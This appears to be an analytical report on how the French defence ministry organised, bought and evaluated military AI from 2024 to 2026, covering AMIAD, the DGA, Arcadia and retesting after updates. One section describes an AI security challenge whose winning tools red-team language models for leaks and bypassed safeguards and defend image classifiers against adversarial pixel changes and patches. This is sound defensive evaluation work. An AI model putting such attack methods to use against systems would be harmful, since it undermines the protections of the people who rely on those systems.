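In her 2024 report, Le Hénanff had already complained about overlapping responsibilities. Several services had started similar AI projects, and industrial firms had told her they worried about how the ministry divided the work. She wanted the ministry to clarify AMIAD's role in relation to DGA MI, the AID and three digital services. She also wanted AMIAD to have strong powers, although the same report described it as an agency that would not dictate AI policy to other services.

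At the January 2025 hearing, the deputy Aurélien Saintoul asked who gave AMIAD its orders and how it dealt with the DGA and the ministry's digital services. Rondepierre replied that he worked under the minister and was free to choose what he considered useful in AI. He said that in practice he consulted the armed forces, the DGA and the administration, and combined their needs into a plan for each field. He added that AMIAD had tried not to take over other services' work, a balancing act that he said was working well "for the moment".

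The reply covers how the ministry chooses projects, which was most of what Saintoul had asked. No deputy asked who has the final say when AMIAD and the DGA disagree about whether a finished system is good enough, and the reply does not cover it.

Le Hénanff asked how a new digital commissariat, planned to combine the ministry's digital services, would affect AMIAD's autonomy. Rondepierre said AMIAD would eventually join it, and the ministry could start thinking about the merger from late 2026, once the agency had grown. He expected to remain attached to the minister and to hand over some of his work on computing infrastructure. This would let AMIAD concentrate more on AI, but would not in itself separate its developers from its evaluators.

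### Closer ties in 2026

AMIAD gained a larger role in purchasing in June 2026, when the minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. The Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle : L’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. The decision lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures under European law, and AMIAD is responsible for carrying it out. Vautrin said some delays could fall from months to weeks. The announcement does not mention qualification or changes to testing.

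Rondepierre was also seeking allied support for a NATO centre on defence AI in Rennes. By October 2026, he and General Cyril Carcy had won the backing of several European governments, according to La Lettre's *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) reports that the centre is due to open in summer 2027 and that its work will include evaluation. Shared test methods could help France define its own certificates, but nothing published so far gives the centre a role in French approvals.

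Under Patrick Pailloux, who became its head in late 2025, the DGA was revising its contract clauses to require open systems that could take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). A weapon submitted for qualification could then contain an AMIAD model. The DGA would have to decide whether the weapon met its requirements, while the head of AMIAD, which had built the model, would be the ministry's technical authority on it.

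## 2024 to 2026: how military AI has been tested and bought

In April 2025, experts from the DGA and AMIAD sat on the jury for the ministry's AI security challenge. The AID and the armed forces' cyber defence command, COMCYBER, organised the challenge to find technologies that protect systems containing AI or detect attacks on them. More than ten entrants took part, from start-ups and laboratories to large companies. On 30 April the jury gave prizes to PRISM Eval, a small company, and CEA-List, a digital research institute of the French atomic energy commission. The Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) describes the winning tools but gives no judging criteria or scores, so outsiders can't tell how well the tools performed or how close the other entries came to winning.

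### What the winning tools check

PRISM Eval's tool, BET Eval, tests large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots such as the ministry's own GenIAlly. It combines elementary types of attack to cover a wide range of possible attacks, then checks whether the model produces dangerous content, reveals sensitive information or ignores its safeguards. These checks are useful for a chatbot with access to ministry files. However, BET Eval is not designed to detect factual errors in answers to ordinary questions, so a chatbot that resists every attack may still give an officer the wrong range for a missile.

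CEA-List entered two tools for protecting systems such as image classifiers against altered inputs. One of them, PyRAT, deals with changes too small for a person to notice. Suppose a grey photograph has 10,000 pixels, and an attacker can lighten each pixel by one shade, darken it by one shade or leave it alone. That allows 3 to the power 10,000 different pictures, far too many to test one by one. PyRAT uses formal verification, which covers them all together. In a typical check, an engineer chooses an image *x* and a tolerance *ε*, and the tool tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from the matching pixel in *x* by more than *ε*.

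A successful proof is stronger than any number of trials, but it covers only the images and the tolerance the engineer chose. It also doesn't establish that the original label was right. PyRAT could prove that a network's label stays the same within that tolerance even if the network has mistaken a farmer's lorry for a troop carrier.

The other tool, PARTICUL, deals with visible changes, such as a patch stuck on an object. It finds parts that recur across a set of images, such as what might be wheels and windscreens for lorries, and uses them to calculate a confidence score for each new image. A low score could warn a gunner not to rely on the label. The army would have to choose the threshold carefully, because gunners will soon ignore the warnings if every muddy lorry sets one off.

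The ministry did not announce an order for either tool when it awarded the prizes, and it is unclear whether any programme has used them since.

### What the contracts require

The 2019 strategy called for the ministry to be able to audit the algorithms and any training data in critical applications such as weapons. A supplier has little reason to allow this unless a law or contract requires it. The European Union's AI Act excludes AI used for military purposes, as the ministry's defence ethics committee pointed out in its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, so any such requirement has to come from French rules or the contracts themselves.

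In December 2025 the DGA awarded Airbus Defence and Space a framework contract worth up to €50 million to add AI to military systems (Airbus, 2025). The contract covers information systems that the company and Airbus Helicopters supply, and AMIAD is working with Airbus and the DGA on the project. The first task is to improve Spationav, France's maritime surveillance system, by automatically merging its data with satellite data.

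Software that merges such data must determine whether a radar contact and a satellite detection are the same ship. A smuggler sailing near a trawler may vanish from the screen if the software treats the two ships as one, and the navy may send a patrol boat after a ship that does not exist if it counts one ship twice. A good specification would limit both errors and state the weather and traffic in which the DGA will measure them. Airbus did not mention openness, audit or testing in its announcement, and the contract does not seem to be public.

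Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, has an agreement to give the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and several public research bodies access to its models, software and services, according to gend.co's *Mistral AI wins French defence AI framework agreement* (2026), a vendor's blog post. AMIAD oversees the agreement, and the models run on French infrastructure. French hosting makes it easier to protect secret data and harder for a foreign supplier to cut off the service, but it does not affect whether the models' answers are correct.

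Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) says that the ministry and Mistral are collaborating on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data, and on completing key defence products. The company gave no terms for audit or testing.

The uses of Mistral's models differ greatly in how much harm an error could do. Thierry lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, an experimental robotic combat unit. Pendragon is due by 2027 and will coordinate aerial drones with ground robots, according to the Senate report *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026). A lawyer can correct a badly drafted clause before anyone signs it, but a robot that turns into the wrong street may come under fire before anyone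 notices. One standard could hardly suit both, so the ministry would need to set separate tests for each use, but it does not seem to have published any.

In June 2026, Catherine Vautrin made defence AI an essential security interest, a decision that concerns how the Ministère des Armées chooses suppliers more than what it demands of their products. The wording matches Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a member state to protect its essential security interests in the arms trade. The ministry argued that ordinary procurement makes it hard to combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers. It also wanted to choose which dependencies on others to accept.

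A French company trusted to keep secrets can still deliver unreliable AI, such as a detector that fails in snow, and the ministry announced no new duty to test or audit. Faster purchasing need not weaken testing, since the ministry could sign a contract in three weeks and then spend four months on trials. But the trials are the obvious thing to cut if the army wants the system in three months.

The DGA's review of its contract clauses may have more effect on evaluation. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported on 2 November that the DGA wanted to use its purchasing to impose open architectures. In an open architecture, documented connections let one company's software work inside another company's equipment. An evaluator could feed the same recorded images to three rival detectors through the same connection and compare the results.

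However, a detector can be fully compatible with an open connection while its maker keeps the training data secret. The new clauses do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the DGA will require access to training data as well as open connections.

### Arcadia

The largest AI purchase under way is probably Arcadia, command software for the French general staff. It is meant to link sensors, weapons and command posts, and to use AI to help commanders interpret the information. France presents it as an alternative to the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir developed and NATO began using in 2025. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French Army, questioned whether France should adopt Maven "blindly".

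*NATO drills* (Rommen, 2026) lists Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus among the firms that helped develop Arcadia. They may not all build the final version, because companies were still competing for the contracts in October 2026. Thales had built a contender in five months and planned to bid on every layer of the software, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026). The French version, *Thales : Patrice Caine joue son va-tout pour capter les milliards* (2026), names Systematic and ChapsVision as rivals and values the programme at billions of euros.

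France also sought European funding for Arcadia but did not get it. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported that the project seemed too French for the time being, although the shortlisted bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries.

French forces had already tried Arcadia in two exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, according to Defence24. They planned to take it to a NATO exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. That exercise focuses on interoperability, the ability of allied systems to work together, and French officials say they designed Arcadia to meet NATO's standards for it.

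Success there would not show that Arcadia gives commanders an accurate picture. If two drones report the same artillery battery from different sides, the software might count two batteries. An allied headquarters could then receive a perfectly formatted message and still prepare for twice as many guns as the enemy has. To find such errors, evaluators would need to compare the software's picture with the known position of every battery in an exercise. The ministry does not seem to have published results of that kind.

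Arcadia's design makes evaluation harder. It links command posts and servers in the field in a mesh, so that the rest can carry on if the enemy destroys one of them. Rommen describes Maven as more centralised. If two of Arcadia's command posts lose contact, they may work from different pictures of the battle. They may also be running different models if an update has reached only one of them. Testers would have to cut the links, restore them, and check how the software resolves the contradictions.

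Journalists saw a presentation of Arcadia on 29 September 2026. *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026) reports that it will enter service no earlier than the end of 2027. No public source appears to name the body that will evaluate it. If it follows the ordinary route for weapon programmes, the DGA will qualify it, and AMIAD could issue an opinion on the AI. If several companies win contracts for different layers, someone will also have to be responsible for the assembled system, which could fail even if each layer meets its own specification.

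### The dispute over updates

Whoever evaluates Arcadia will probably have to do so repeatedly because its software will change. In Ukraine, the enemy takes six weeks on average to respond to a new technology, according to Le Gleut and colleagues. A six-month approval process would deliver a countermeasure long after the enemy had switched to something else.

Helsing, a German company that sells military AI, argued for a different process in *Vers la Software-Defined Assurance* (2024). By "assurance" it means all the work that gives people grounds to trust a system in operations, including qualification and certification. Helsing objects that armed forces assess a system once and then not again until its mid-life refit 10 to 15 years later, if at all. It wants assurance to continue throughout the system's service. The software would record what happens in operations, engineers would use the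 records to find conditions that the tests had missed, and largely automated tests would check each new version. The forces could start using a system in one environment and extend its use as evidence accumulated.

The white paper also proposes that the state own the test data, the simulators and the standard descriptions of operating conditions, even when companies build them. This is the best part of the proposal, because otherwise the company that supplies a detector may also supply the only images for testing it. Helsing admits that it has exaggerated the contrast with current practice and that some programmes already work roughly as it recommends.

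Thales reaches similar conclusions in *Maîtriser l'IA de confiance* but puts more emphasis on engineering before delivery. Its engineers first describe the conditions in which the system will operate, including rare combinations of events, and then check that the training data cover them. They test the model on development computers and again on the hardware that will carry it, because engineers often compress a model to fit into a vehicle, which can change its results. Thales also wants incremental qualification, in which evaluators approve a system in stages as it develops, so that the armed forces can receive updates quickly.

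Both companies would gain from faster approval of their products, but their argument about the pace of change is sound. The DGA's rules already allow much of what they want, since the programme directorate can ask for a new safety opinion whenever a system changes. But the circular on these opinions, signed three days after the date on Helsing's paper, does not require a new opinion after each change. It also doesn't state whether retraining counts as a change, so a manager with a deadline could decide that it doesn't.

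Computers can handle much of the extra testing. A computer that processes 20 recorded images a second would need an hour to run the 72,000 trials in the earlier vehicle detector example. Computers can't do the same for missile firings or for trials that need a crew in a vehicle.

Frequent retesting also creates a statistical problem that neither company's proposal solves. Suppose a supplier retrains that detector 20 times, every version still fails once in 1,000 cases, and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh set of 3,000 trials. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the army fields whichever version passes, it will probably field a detector that should have failed.

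The remedy requires fairly little extra testing. With about 6,000 trials for each version, the chance that any of the 20 wrongly passes falls back to 5%. But the evaluator has to know how many versions the supplier has tried and must keep the test images from the supplier, and a contract could require both.

Common standards would spare each programme from inventing such rules. Thales and Airbus jointly chair a working group on AI at EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, which is preparing guidance on certifying AI in critical systems. French industry therefore has considerable influence over rules that military buyers may later adopt. Helsing warns against relying too much on civil standards, because armed forces have different needs. An airline can ground an aircraft while engineers investigate a fault, but an army under attack may have to use a doubtful system because it has no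 other.

### The ethics committee on evaluation and human control

The defence ethics committee wrote its opinion on AI at the minister's request. It finished the text after the Eurosatory arms fair of June 2024, which the text mentions, and the English edition dates from 2025. The committee recommends a middle course between approving a system once and reassessing it constantly. It says the ministry should test and verify a system for defined uses, and revise those checks as the system and its uses change, as often as the stakes warrant. On this view, a gun sight would need retesting more often than the offline translation app that AMIAD showed at Eurosatory. The committee also says the requirements should be proportionate to both the expected benefits and the risks.

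The committee also explains more clearly when a weapon in service needs a new legal review, which is when an innovation changes the weapon's functions in a way that could cast doubt on the previous legal opinion. Retraining a gun sight to recognise pick-up trucks as possible targets would seem to meet that test, because civilians drive them too, while retraining it on sharper pictures of tanks it already recognises might not. The committee wants particular care taken, from development to use, where AI identifies or classifies targets or helps to open fire.

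It is unclear whether the ministry has formally answered these recommendations. France told the United Nations in 2025 that its legal review methods would have to adapt to machine learning, as the committee had recommended, but that does not show that the ministry accepted the other recommendations.

The committee's opinion goes further on human control than the 2019 strategy, which called for human validation without explaining how to test it. The committee asks for experiments and for ergonomic studies that account for fatigue, stress and skill in realistic conditions, including when equipment is failing. Soldiers should learn to notice when an AI function has degraded and take over from it, and should keep the skills to fight without it. They must also be free to reject what the system proposes, and their superiors should treat such doubts as legitimate.

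DeMAIA, one of the committee's own examples, shows why such studies matter. The software, which AMIAD also showed at Eurosatory, analyses images from six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around any equipment or person it detects, up to three kilometres away. A crew that gets used to the rectangles may stop looking at the rest of the screen. To find out whether this happens, evaluators would have to measure how often the crew spots soldiers the software has missed, with the rectangles on and off, as well as how often the software misses a soldier at the edge of a wood. If crews do worse with the rectangles on, they are a less reliable check on the software than they appear to be.

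The committee accepts that the forces will have to automate some tasks, for instance when an enemy launches more drones or missiles at once than people can handle, so it does not want a person to approve every action. It wants commanders to be able to raise or lower the level of automation as circumstances change. This is reasonable, but it adds to the evaluators' work, because a system that waits for the operator's consent will fail in different ways from one that acts unless the operator objects, even if both run the same model. The DGA would have to test each setting or forbid the ones it had not tested.
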